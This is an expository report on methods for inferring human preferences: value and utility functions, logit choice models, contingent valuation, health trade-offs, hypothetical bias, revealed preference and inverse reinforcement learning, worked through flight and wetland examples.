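# Methods for Inferring Human Preferences over Outcomes, and What They Cost

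## Outcomes, attributes and value functions

Preference elicitation means finding out which outcomes people prefer, and often how strongly, to inform decisions. Transport planners use it to judge whether a faster road justifies its cost, health services use it to compare treatments, and AI developers use it to train systems on human judgements. Economists, psychologists, market researchers and decision analysts (who help people structure hard choices) developed its methods largely separately, and machine learning researchers later adopted much of the mathematics. Stanford's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on machine learning from human preferences, traces the lineage from Thurstone's work on comparative judgement in psychology (1927), through Bradley and Terry's model of paired comparisons (1952), to McFadden's econometrics of choice (1974).

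The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another, rather than a judgment that either is good. In this report, the items are outcomes, which are consequences that a person can judge better or worse than one another. An attribute is a feature on which outcomes differ, such as price or travel time.

A value function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists only if the person can compare every pair and their preferences never form a cycle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. The usual argument against cycles is the "money pump": a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. Real people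 may not meet these conditions, and the RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* doubts that the people who label text for AI training do.

### A traveller choosing flights

Suppose a traveller is choosing among flights to the same city and cares only about price and journey time. Prices run from $400 to $1,000, and journeys last 20 to 40 hours. The traveller would pay $20 to shorten the journey by an hour, whatever the ticket price and journey length. Flight A costs $700 and takes 25 hours. Flight B costs $550 and takes 35 hours.

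The $20 figure is a willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to obtain an improvement. It is enough to rank every flight, because each flight is as good as a 40-hour flight that costs $20 less for every hour under 40. Flight A saves 15 hours, worth $300, so it is as good as a 40-hour flight at $400. Flight B saves five hours, worth $100, so it is as good as a 40-hour flight at $450. The traveller therefore prefers A by $50.

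These adjusted prices run from $0 for the best possible flight ($400 and 20 hours) to $1,000 for the worst ($1,000 and 40 hours). To turn them into a value function that runs from 0 at the worst to 1 at the best, divide by 1,000 and subtract from 1:

value = 1 − [price − 20 × (40 − hours)] / 1,000

Rearranging separates the two attributes:

value = 0.6 × (1,000 − price)/600 + 0.4 × (40 − hours)/20

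Each fraction is a score from 0 to 1 on one attribute. The weights, 0.6 and 0.4, measure how much value a person gains when an attribute moves from the worst to the best level in a stated range. Moving from $1,000 to $400 is worth $600 to the traveller, and moving from 40 hours to 20 saves 20 hours at $20 each, which is worth $400. These amounts are 0.6 and 0.4 of the $1,000 total.

| Flight | Price score | Time score | Value |
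|---|---|---|---|
| A ($700, 25 hours) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60 |
| B ($550, 35 hours) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55 |

An attribute's weight is meaningful only relative to the attribute's range. If the most expensive ticket cost $600 instead of $1,000, the price range would be only $200, and the weights would become one third for price and two thirds for time, even though the traveller's tastes would be the same and an hour would still be worth $20. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* states the general principle that, other things being equal, the greater an attribute's range, the greater its weight should be. "Price matters more to me than time" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker also gives the ranges of price and time.

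### When adding up is legitimate

An additive value function sums a separate score for each attribute and is the standard form in applied work. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, cite one with 134 attributes that analysts built to evaluate 43 concepts for future US Air Force systems.

With three or more attributes, an additive function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-offs a person makes among some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose the flights also differed in their seats. A traveller who would pay $20 to avoid an hour in a cramped seat, but only $5 to avoid an hour in a flat bed, violates this condition because the exchange rate between money and time depends on the seat. No sum of separate scores for price, time and seat can represent those preferences.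 Other forms, including multiplicative ones, can represent some preferences that violate the condition. With only two attributes, an additive function requires a further condition on how trade-offs correspond across levels, as Smith and Dyer note. The flight example with only price and time meets it because an hour is worth $20 at every price and travel time.

### Order and strength

Ordinal data show which of two outcomes is better, and cardinal data also show by how much. The statement "A is better than B" is ordinal, so any numbers that put A above B represent it equally well, whether 0.60 and 0.55 or 100 and 1. An ordinal preference still gives some information about the trade-off. Flight A costs $150 more than flight B and saves ten hours, so a traveller who prefers A must value an hour at more than $15, but the preference doesn't show how much more.

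Smith and Dyer illustrate cardinal information with a new doctor who rates five cities as places to work. San Francisco scores 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If these scores measure strength of preference, moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). If only the order mattered, scores of 100, 99, 98, 97 and 0 would work equally well.

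Some economists have asked what a "bigger improvement" could mean, since no single choice between two cities corresponds to it. Smith and Dyer quote Mark Machina, who wrote that he would answer such a question "by asking what it meant". One reply is to express improvements in money. In the flight example, the gap of 0.05 between A and B is equivalent to $50, which describes what the traveller would trade. Smith initially hoped that using willingness to pay would make assumptions about strength of preference unnecessary, but accepts Dyer's answer that the simple version contains them. It assumes that an improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others, and that value is linear in money. Value is not linear for a traveller who minds a price increase from $900 to $1,000 more than one from $400 to $500.

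A utility function is a value function whose numbers also predict choices between gambles. According to *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, a value function is enough when each option leads to one known outcome, but a utility function is necessary when an option could lead to several. Ordinal numbers, which only rank outcomes, can't predict choices between gambles. *Decision Theory* shows this with two 50-50 gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes but gives the second gamble the higher average.

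To measure utility, an interviewer looks for a gamble that the person finds exactly as good as a sure thing. In the encyclopedia's example, a holidaymaker likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If this person finds a holiday in Bangkok as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 on a scale where they are 1 and 5. Similarly, a cautious traveller might give up flight A, which has a value of 0.60, only if offered at least a 75% chance of the best flight, with the worst flight as the alternative. The utility of A would then be 0.75, and the difference between its value and its utility reflects the traveller's attitude to risk.

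### From values to choices

The value function implies that the traveller always picks A over B. Real people are less regular. They misread a departure time, change their minds, or care about things the researcher did not record. The random utility model allows for this by adding an error to each value, so that the traveller picks A whenever

v(A) + error(A) > v(B) + error(B)

Turning this into a probability requires an assumption about the errors, usually that they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution. Under this distribution, the chance that an error falls below x is exp(−exp(−μx)), where exp(y) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power y, and a larger μ means smaller errors. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a course text on travel choices, justifies this distribution on the practical grounds that it is close to the bell-shaped normal curve and yields a formula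 that can be computed directly.

Write d for the gap v(A) − v(B). If the error on A happens to equal x, the traveller picks A when the error on B is below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−μ(x + d))). Averaging this over every possible x, and substituting s = exp(−μx), leaves the integral of exp(−s(1 + exp(−μd))) for s from zero to infinity. The result is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ[v(A) − v(B)]))

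This is the Bradley–Terry model, which economists call the logit model for two options. The chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference in their values. With μ = 20, the gap of 0.05 between the flights gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Doubling the gap to 0.10 raises that chance to 88%, but increasing it from 0.25 to 0.30 raises the chance only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The curve is S-shaped and steepest where the options are nearly equal in value.

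The error can also represent differences in taste between people, rather than one person's inconsistency. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden derives choice probabilities from a distribution of tastes across a population, in which people switch from one alternative to another at different tipping points. Under this interpretation, 73% is the share of travellers who buy A.

The same reasoning applies to larger sets of options. The probability of choosing an option is the exponential of μ times its value, divided by the sum of such terms over all the options. The ratio between two options' probabilities therefore does not depend on what else is available, which sometimes gives absurd results. Suppose a second airline adds an exact copy of flight B. Most people would expect the two copies to split B's 27% between them. The formula instead cuts A from 73% to 58%, because it treats the copy's error as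 independent of the original's.

### What choices leave open

Adding 10 to the value of every flight leaves the differences between flights unchanged, so it changes no probability. Choices therefore cannot determine the zero of the scale. They also cannot determine its unit, because the formula contains only the product of μ and the value gap. A gap of 0.05 with μ = 20 predicts the same choices as a gap of 0.5 with μ = 2. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* points out that analysts commonly set μ to 1 and let the estimated coefficients absorb it, though the true scale still exists.

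With that convention, the traveller's value falls by 0.02 for each extra dollar and by 0.4 for each extra hour. Flight A loses 3 points to B on price (150 × 0.02) and gains 4 on time (10 × 0.4), a net lead of 1, which again gives 73%. Changing the scale would change both coefficients but not their ratio, 0.4/0.02, which gives the $20 value of an hour. A second traveller with coefficients half as large might care half as much about flights or might choose more erratically, and we cannot tell which from choices alone.

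Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the same result for AI training, where developers fit a reward function (the score an AI system is trained to increase) to people's choices between pairs of responses and can recover only differences in reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, they can fit it by logistic regression on the differences in features, just as one would estimate the traveller's coefficients from differences in price and hours.

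Errors make it possible to infer the strength of a preference from repeated choices between a given pair of options. As μ grows without limit, the traveller picks A every time, and a gap of 0.05 looks the same as a gap of 0.5. The strength has to be estimated from how often the traveller makes the less likely choice, and the estimate is only as good as the assumed distribution of errors.

### Five sources of information

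Researchers infer stated preferences from what people say, including hypothetical choices, and revealed preferences from choices with real consequences. Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income*, observe that people make no choices that would reveal their preferences about many things they care about, such as their health, so researchers have to ask, which they can do in several ways.

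| Source | What the person supplies | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Survey valuations | An amount they would pay or accept for a change | "I would pay $200 to arrive ten hours sooner" |
| Behaviour | Choices with real consequences | Buys A when B is also on sale |
| Judgements of options | Choices, rankings or ratings of particular options | "A is better than B", or 7 out of 10 for A |
| Stated weights | The importance of each attribute over its range | 60 points for $1,000 to $400, 40 points for 40 hours to 20 |
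| Explicit models | A rule, in a formula or in words | "Count each hour as $20 and take the lowest total" |

If the traveller answered perfectly, every row would be consistent with the same value function. The rows differ in how much one answer reveals about that function. The stated $200 fixes the value of an hour, whereas the purchase of A shows only that an hour is worth more than $15, and a researcher needs many such purchases at different prices to narrow it down. Unlike the survey answer, though, the purchase cost the traveller real money.

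### Yardsticks

The hit rate is the share of new choices that a fitted preference model predicts correctly. The choices must be new because a flexible enough model can reproduce the choices it was fitted to and still predict others badly. Random guessing between two options scores 50% on average. The highest achievable hit rate is often below 100%. If the traveller picks A over B 73% of the time, even the true value function predicts only 73% of those choices correctly. Hit rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, because they will be higher in a study with many pairs where one option is chosen much more often than the other.

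Test–retest reliability is how closely a person's answers agree when they are asked the same question again. For flights A and B, two independent answers would match 61% of the time (0.73 squared plus 0.27 squared), even though the traveller's underlying values did not change. Low reliability can therefore mean noisy answers or changing preferences. High reliability does not prove that answers are accurate, because a person can repeat the same mistake.

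Da Costa and colleagues use the term convergent validity for whether different methods give similar results, for example $20 an hour from a survey and $22 from ticket purchases. Two methods that share a bias will also agree. Comparing a result with a value believed to be true would be a stronger test, but Da Costa and colleagues report a debate over whether this is a separate test, since the benchmark usually comes from another method.

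Testing whether a method can recover a known value function avoids that difficulty. The researcher invents a traveller who values an hour at $20, generates noisy choices from the formula above, and checks whether the method returns $20. This is the only test here in which the right answer is certain, but the simulated people behave as the model assumes, so a method can pass and still fail with real people.

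The cost of a method consists of the time that respondents and researchers spend, the difficulty of the questions, and the money. These do not always increase together. For example, a person can state the weight of an attribute in seconds but find the question baffling. Making twenty choices between flights takes longer, but each choice is easy.

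## Asking people what outcomes are worth to them

The most direct way to learn what an outcome is worth to someone is to ask them. In contingent valuation, respondents say what they would pay for a change that isn't sold in markets, such as cleaner air or relief from an illness. They value the change as a whole, whereas choice experiments vary several attributes at once. Health researchers often ask how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, instead of how much they would pay. Economists also infer trade-offs indirectly from how satisfied people say they are with their lives.

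### Contingent valuation, step by step

In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) borrow a textbook example in which a project would buy marginal farmland and let it return to wetland for migrating birds. The researcher begins by describing the change, including what will happen without the project, and respondents fill any gaps in the description with their own guesses. In a small health survey that Da Costa and colleagues review, some people were puzzled that their spending would fall after their health improved, because they expected good health to let them spend more.

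The researcher next chooses the payment vehicle, which is the way people would pay, such as a tax, a higher price or a donation. For something everyone can enjoy, a tax works better than a donation because it is compulsory. A respondent who wants the wetland can promise a large donation to get the project started and then pay nothing. Even so, 22% of the articles that Whitehead and colleagues reanalysed used donations. The researcher should also remind people that their budget is limited and that other wetlands exist.

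The researcher then asks for a value in one of four main formats.

| Format | Question | Advantages | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What is the most you would pay?" | Gives an amount for each person, with no hint of a reasonable answer | Hard to answer; many people skip it, say zero or name huge sums |
| Payment card | "Which of these amounts is closest to the most you would pay?" | No opening price; fewer extreme answers | The range and spacing of the amounts can sway people |
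| Referendum | "Would you vote for the project if it cost you $20?" | Easy; can make honesty the best policy | Reveals little per answer; some people say yes too readily |
| Bidding game | "Would you pay $20? What about $30?" and so on until the answer changes | Easy; narrows down each person's amount | The opening price can sway people; some say yes too readily |

Analysts use follow-up questions to check whether respondents understood the scenario and to learn why they answered as they did. Some people value a change but object to paying for it, and analysts usually drop their "protest" answers. These can be hard to tell from the answers of people who place no value on the change. In a French survey, a fifth of 435 respondents said they would not have given up any income to avoid their health problems of the previous year.

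Early studies used open questions, but the referendum became the standard format after a US government panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow endorsed it in 1993. Its main attraction is that it gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who values the wetland at $30 should vote yes at a tax of $20 and no at $40, provided they believe that the vote could affect the decision and that everyone would have to pay. A second question at a new price weakens this incentive, because the respondent may conclude that the price is negotiable.

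Different question formats often produce different values, and incentives may explain much of the difference. In an experiment described by Da Costa and colleagues, Vossler and Zawojska (2020) randomly made one amount binding after people had answered. Open questions, payment cards, and one-price and two-price referendums then gave similar distributions of willingness to pay.

### From votes to a dollar value

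A vote for the wetland at $20 shows only that it is worth at least $20 to the voter. Researchers therefore assign different prices to different people at random and study how the share of yes votes falls as the price rises. In the wetland example, prices run from $5 to $50, and the share falls from 91% to 2%. Whitehead and colleagues fit the logit model to these votes:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.80 − 0.14 × price)))

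The value of the wetland is 2.80 and the value of a dollar is 0.14, both on the model's arbitrary scale. The wetland is therefore worth 2.80/0.14 = $20, and at that price half the respondents vote yes. The curve is symmetric, so $20 is both the median and the mean willingness to pay. A more cautious calculation, the Turnbull estimator, makes no assumption about the curve's shape. If 60% would pay $15 and 45% would pay $20, it counts the 15% who would pay $15 but not $20 as willing to pay only $15. It gives $18 for the wetland, and the other methods that Whitehead and colleagues tried gave between $18 and $21.

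Real survey data are messier. Whitehead and colleagues reconstructed 120 data sets from 51 articles and found that in 22% of comparisons between prices, more people voted yes at the higher price. On average, about 23% still voted yes at the highest price, so the analyst has to guess how much more they would pay. The simple mean of willingness to pay was negative in 18% of the data sets and statistically indistinguishable from zero in another 11%. A common correction, which ignores the part of the curve below zero, gave an average of more than 1,000 in local currencies, compared with 332 for the Turnbull lower bound. Both figures came from the same votes, so whether a project passes a cost–benefit analysis could depend on the formula used.

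Larger samples and more questions per person both help. In Decancq and Nys's (2021) method, respondents compare their own life with one in perfect health on half their income. If they prefer the healthy life, the next comparison offers it on a quarter of their income. If they then prefer their own life, the next offer is three eighths of their income, and so on. People may also answer "I don't know". According to Da Costa and colleagues, 95.4% of the US respondents made choices that no constant exchange rate between income and health could explain. An analyst therefore can't calculate the value of a large health improvement by multiplying the value of a small one, as was possible for the traveller's flights at a constant $20 an hour.

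### Trading years of life and risks of death

A health service that must choose between funding hip replacements and cancer drugs needs a common unit to compare their benefits. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and death as 0. A year with an illness usually falls between the two, and researchers commonly use two kinds of question to find out where.

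In a time trade-off, the respondent chooses between living 10 years with a condition, then dying, and living a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the two lives seem equally good. If that happens at 7 years, and a year is worth q with the condition and 1 in full health, then 10q = 7, so q = 0.7.

A standard gamble works like the earlier lottery between holidays. The sure thing is living with the condition, and the gamble is a treatment that either cures it or kills at once. The interviewer raises the risk of death until the respondent can no longer choose. If the highest acceptable risk is 15%, the condition has the same value as an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death:

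q = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

One person could give both answers without contradiction, but the choice of method would matter a great deal to the health service. A cure that lasts 10 years gains 10 × 0.3 = 3 quality-adjusted life years by the first answer and 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 by the second.

Time preference explains part of the gap. The time trade-off formula counts every year equally, but the years people give up come at the end of life. Someone who cares less about distant years gives them up more easily, so the formula makes the condition look worse than they consider it. Suppose someone accepts seven healthy years in place of ten with the condition, and values each year 5% less than the year before. Seven healthy years are then worth 6.0 times the first year, and ten are worth 8.0 times, so the answer implies a value of 6.0/8.0 = 0.75 rather than 0.7.

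Attitude to risk can explain the rest. A cautious person who would value the condition at 0.75 if no risk were involved might accept only a 15% risk of death, which gives a score of 0.85. The score should reflect that caution if the patient is deciding whether to have dangerous surgery, but the caution distorts a comparison of two safe treatments.

How the interviewer finds the point of indifference also affects people's answers. Da Costa and colleagues report that Attema and Brouwer (2013) found people answered more consistently when they chose between options than when they had to name the amount that would make two options equal. But when choosing, people put extra weight on whichever attribute they consider most important, which biases their answers.

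### Working backwards from life satisfaction

Many large surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. Researchers can regress these scores on income, health and other attributes, which means finding the weights that best predict the scores. A common form is

satisfaction = a + b × ln(income) − c × illness + other attributes

where illness is 1 for people who have a given condition and 0 for everyone else. The logarithm, ln, means that a 10% raise adds the same amount of satisfaction at any income. Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 0.4. For a person with the condition who earns $40,000, a cure would add 0.4 points. Income would have to fall to 40,000 × exp(−0.4/0.5), or about $18,000, to cancel that gain. The implied willingness to pay for the cure is therefore about $22,000 a year. As with the flight coefficients, only the ratio matters.

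The method needs only one extra survey question, and respondents don't have to put a price on their health. But an error in either coefficient causes an error in the result. If the true value of b were 1.0, the cure would be worth about $13,000 instead of $22,000.

Omitted variables are one source of error. Cheerful people may report both better health and more satisfaction, and the regression's estimate for health would then include some of the effect of temperament. Following the same people over time removes this problem as long as their temperament stays the same.

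Reverse causality can also bias these estimates. If being satisfied helps people earn more, the estimated effect of income on satisfaction is too large, and the implied willingness to pay for health is too low. Surprisingly, studies that tried to correct for this found a larger effect of income, which implies lower values for health and other non-monetary attributes. A possible reason is that people misreport their incomes, since random errors in income pull its coefficient towards zero.

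A deeper problem is that satisfaction might not track preference. The method requires people to score one life higher than another exactly when they prefer it, and Da Costa and colleagues point out that researchers can't test this directly. People might choose a less satisfying life for their children's sake, for example. When Benjamin and colleagues (2014) surveyed medical students about hospital training posts, the trade-offs implied by the students' choices differed substantially from those implied by the well-being they expected at each post. Life satisfaction also produced much higher values than contingent valuation in studies of urban regeneration and Olympic medals. It did better in studies of income and leisure, where it ranked people's welfare in much the same order as their actual choices about work did.

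### How far stated amounts exceed real ones

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the consequences are real. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same question format for hypothetical and real payments. The stated amount averaged 2.60 times the real one, but the median ratio was only 1.35, since a few extreme cases, including one ratio of 25, pulled up the average.

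Newer evidence is similar. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, expanded the evidence to 131 studies, and Da Costa and colleagues report that the most recent meta-analyses found a mean ratio of about 2 and a median of about 1.4.

The gap is smaller for consumer goods. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) analysed 115 comparisons and found an average overstatement of 21%, after removing two outliers with ratios of eight or more. They averaged logarithms, which limits the influence of large ratios. For everyday goods, their model predicts an overstatement of 9% when researchers ask directly about price and 19% when they infer willingness to pay from choices among products. For specialty goods, which people search hard for, the figures are 28% and 40%.

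That result seems to contradict Murphy and colleagues, who found less bias with "choice-based" methods, but much of the conflict comes from how the two papers label methods. Murphy and colleagues count referendums and payment cards as choice-based, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count yes/no questions about a price as direct. Both results are consistent with yes/no questions about a single price producing less bias than the alternatives.

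The bias also seems to grow with the amount at stake. Murphy and colleagues predict almost no bias for a stated $10 and a ratio of 2 for a stated $32.50. I would not rely on the first figure, since their simplest model gives a ratio of 1.84 at a stated value of only $7.18. This matters for newer papers that use the method, such as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, which cites the 2005 findings to justify asking what people would pay for better AI answers.

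 The labellers in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) never had to pay the sums they named.

Overstatement is common but not universal. Only 16 of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 comparisons showed understatement, though the marketing textbook chapter *Preference Measurement* warns that direct questions bias answers downward because people don't want to seem indifferent to price. A meta-analysis of willingness to pay for insurance, *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), found no direct support for hypothetical bias. For reductions in the risk of death, stated values average $10.3 million per statistical life (the total that many people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death), while values inferred from behaviour average $13.5 million. These averages come from different studies of different risks, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison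 of hypothetical and real payments for the same good.

People can also underestimate how much money would sway them. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), researchers offered people bonuses to share their purchase histories. Raising a real bonus, for example from $0.05 to $0.20, increased sharing more than people's answers about hypothetical bonuses implied. But the people asked about hypothetical bonuses had just refused a smaller real one, and may have wanted to appear consistent.

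### Anchors and amounts

An anchor is a number that pulls people's answers towards it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked people whether they would buy goods at a price taken from their own Social Security number, then asked the most they would pay. According to *Preference Measurement*, the irrelevant number shifted the amounts people offered, although they still offered more for more of a good. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found much weaker effects when they reran such experiments, so the evidence doesn't show that stated values are arbitrary in general. Opening prices are still a concern in bidding games, however. Dubourg and Loomes (1997) found that the opening price shifted people's best estimates and also the range of amounts they were unsure about.

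Scope insensitivity is a failure to pay more for more of a good. If the traveller offered $200 to save five hours and also $200 to save ten, the first answer would imply that an hour is worth $40 and the second that it is worth $20. Desvousges and colleagues (2012) reviewed 109 contingent valuation studies. According to Da Costa and colleagues, 36% of these studies passed a test of whether willingness to pay rose with the amount of the good, 15% failed and 49% had mixed results.

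Critics such as the economist Jerry Hausman argue that passing isn't enough, because the increase may be implausibly small. They prefer an adding-up test, in which one group values restoring a first wetland, another values adding a second once the first is in place, and a third values both together. The first two amounts should sum to the third. Few studies have run this test, and those that have often fail it. Defenders reply that a second wetland may be worth less than the first, and that the test works only if respondents imagine the first wetland already restored.

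Some studies may fail scope tests because their estimates are too imprecise to show a real response to scope. Whitehead and colleagues reran 52 comparisons in which theory predicts a difference, including nine scope tests. They detected a difference in 60% of the 52 using the Turnbull method, but in only 37% using the standard truncated mean. They also cite a study in which single yes/no questions failed a scope test but a series of them passed, because the extra answers made the estimates more precise. Imprecision can't explain why precise studies fail the adding-up test, however.

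### Remedies

The least expensive remedy is "cheap talk", a script that tells respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019) found that it lowers stated values by about 20% on average across 67 studies. That would reduce a typical ratio of stated to actual value from 1.4 to about 1.1, but a ratio of 2 only to 1.6. A respondent who had no bias could end up understating what they would pay.

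Other remedies include stressing that the survey could affect policy and asking people how certain they are of their answers. Penn and Hu found in their 2018 analysis that both significantly reduce the bias, but Da Costa and colleagues conclude that such remedies generally help only slightly.

Real payments give people a stronger reason to be accurate, provided the rules reward honesty. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, as Schmidt and Bijmolt explain, a person states the most they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the person must buy at that price, and otherwise they can't buy. Suppose an upgrade to a flat bed is worth $200 to a traveller. Stating $250 risks having to pay $230 for it, while stating $150 risks missing it at $170. Stating $200 avoids both mistakes. A Vickrey auction works similarly, because the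 highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bid decides whether someone buys but not what they pay.

Even these benchmarks depend on procedure. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's analysis, the measured bias for everyday goods rose from 9% to 33% when participants had practised with mock auctions before the real one. Researchers also cannot sell someone a restored wetland or ten years without arthritis. For public projects, the closest substitute for a real sale is a referendum with a compulsory tax and a believable link to policy, and several studies that met these conditions found no hypothetical bias.

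Incentives can get people to report their preferences honestly, but can't give them preferences they haven't yet formed. Da Costa and colleagues think helping respondents work out what they want is an especially promising research direction. Burone and Decancq (2023) gave the same people both contingent valuation questions and the income-halving comparisons described above. Respondents with precise preferences answered consistently across the two methods, while those less sure how to compare the options were less consistent.

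## Inferring preferences from observed behaviour

Economists often study purchases to infer what they call "revealed preference", a term that comes from Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s. Machine learning researchers infer preferences from long sequences of actions, and social media companies similarly treat a click as a sign of what a user wants.

### What a purchase implies

As before, buying flight A ($700, 25 hours) over flight B ($550, 35 hours) implies that an hour is worth at least $15 to the traveller. Suppose the traveller later buys a 30-hour flight for $700 instead of a 22-hour flight for $900. The rejected flight would have saved eight hours for $200, so an hour is worth at most $25. Together, the two purchases put the value of an hour between $15 and $25.

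Only a close choice can narrow this range. If the traveller takes a 20-hour flight for $400 over a 30-hour flight for $900, we learn only that they prefer cheaper, faster flights. Choices also contain errors. In the earlier example, the traveller picks B 27% of the time, and a researcher who saw only one of those purchases would wrongly conclude that an hour is worth at most $15. Economists therefore usually fit a model such as the logit to many purchases.

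Da Costa and colleagues list the main assumptions behind revealed preference: people have perfect information, face no market constraints and choose without behavioural distortions. We could infer little from the first purchase if flight B had sold out, if the airline's website hid a long layover, or if the traveller misread the price. If an employer paid for the ticket, the traveller might buy A even if they valued an hour at $1.

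People may also adapt their preferences to limited circumstances, as Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. For example, someone who has never been able to afford a direct flight may stop wanting one.

### Testing choices for consistency

A person's purchases can be inconsistent. If a traveller paid $30 to save an hour on one trip and refused to pay $10 to save an hour on the next, no fixed value of an hour would explain both choices. A more general test of consistency doesn't need a formula for value. Suppose someone spends $500 on each of two holidays, all of it on hotel nights and restaurant meals.

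| Holiday | Price of a night | Price of a meal | Purchase | Cost of the other holiday's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $50 | 4 nights, 2 meals | $400 |
| 2 | $50 | $100 | 2 nights, 4 meals | $400 |

On the first holiday, this person bought four nights and two meals when they could have bought two nights and four meals and had $100 left over, so they seem to prefer four nights and two meals. On the second holiday, they bought two nights and four meals when they could have bought four nights and two meals, which suggests the opposite preference. If more is always better, no value function can explain both purchases.

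With many purchases, a researcher looks for longer loops of comparisons. Purchase i is revealed to be at least as good as purchase j if j would have cost no more than i at the prices the person faced when buying i. The data fail the test if a chain of these comparisons leads from i to j, but i would have cost less than j at the prices the person faced when buying j.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite set of purchases without such a loop fits some value function that rises with quantity. To find one, the researcher looks for a value U and a positive number λ (the value of an extra dollar) for each purchase, such that for every pair

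U(i) ≤ U(j) + λ(j) × [cost of i at j's prices − cost of j at j's prices]

A computer can quickly solve these inequalities or show that they have no solution. For the two holidays, the inequalities are U(1) ≤ U(2) − 100λ(2) and U(2) ≤ U(1) − 100λ(1). Each value would have to be lower than the other, so they have no solution.

Afriat also proposed a measure of how close a person's purchases come to being consistent. The holiday purchases score 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we count an option as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of what the person spent.

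Passing a consistency test can be weak evidence that someone's choices reflect their preferences. If someone spends more every year while prices stay the same, they could never have afforded this year's purchases on last year's budget, so their choices cannot form a preference cycle. A smoker who wants to quit could also pass by buying cigarettes consistently.

### Inferring the value of safety from wages

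Economists use revealed preference to estimate what people would pay for safety, which isn't sold separately. Suppose two jobs are identical except that, each year, one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death and pays $1,000 more. If 10,000 workers take the riskier job, they receive a total of $10 million in extra pay a year, and the extra risk kills one of them on average. For workers who find the two jobs equally good, the implied value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million.

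Real jobs differ in many ways, so economists fit an equation to data on many workers:

annual wage = a + b × annual risk of death + other features of the job and worker

Here b is the value of a statistical life. The estimate is too low if dangerous jobs also tend to pay less for some reason missing from the equation, and it means little if workers don't know the risks or have no safer job to choose. The people who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their wages may understate what safety is worth to everyone else.

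### From single choices to sequences of actions

Many actions make sense only as part of a plan. If a traveller flies to a hub, waits six hours and flies on, we can infer little about what they want from the wait alone. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers preferences from sequences of actions by searching for a reward function that fits them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer specifies the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high reward.

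The researcher first describes the situation as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Each policy earns a total reward of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, looked for reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more on average.

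A reward of zero everywhere makes any observed policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because every policy then earns zero. To avoid such useless answers, Ng and Russell chose the reward function that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

Many later methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action. This is the logit model again, with Q in place of value and β in place of μ. Under this assumption, a person whose reward was always zero would act at random, so a traveller who reliably takes the same route provides evidence against a reward of zero.

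Other ambiguities remain. The traveller might fly through the hub because it is cheap or because they like its restaurants. Both explanations predict the same route, but a trip on which the hub costs more would distinguish between them. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work showed that combining information from several environments reduces this kind of ambiguity.

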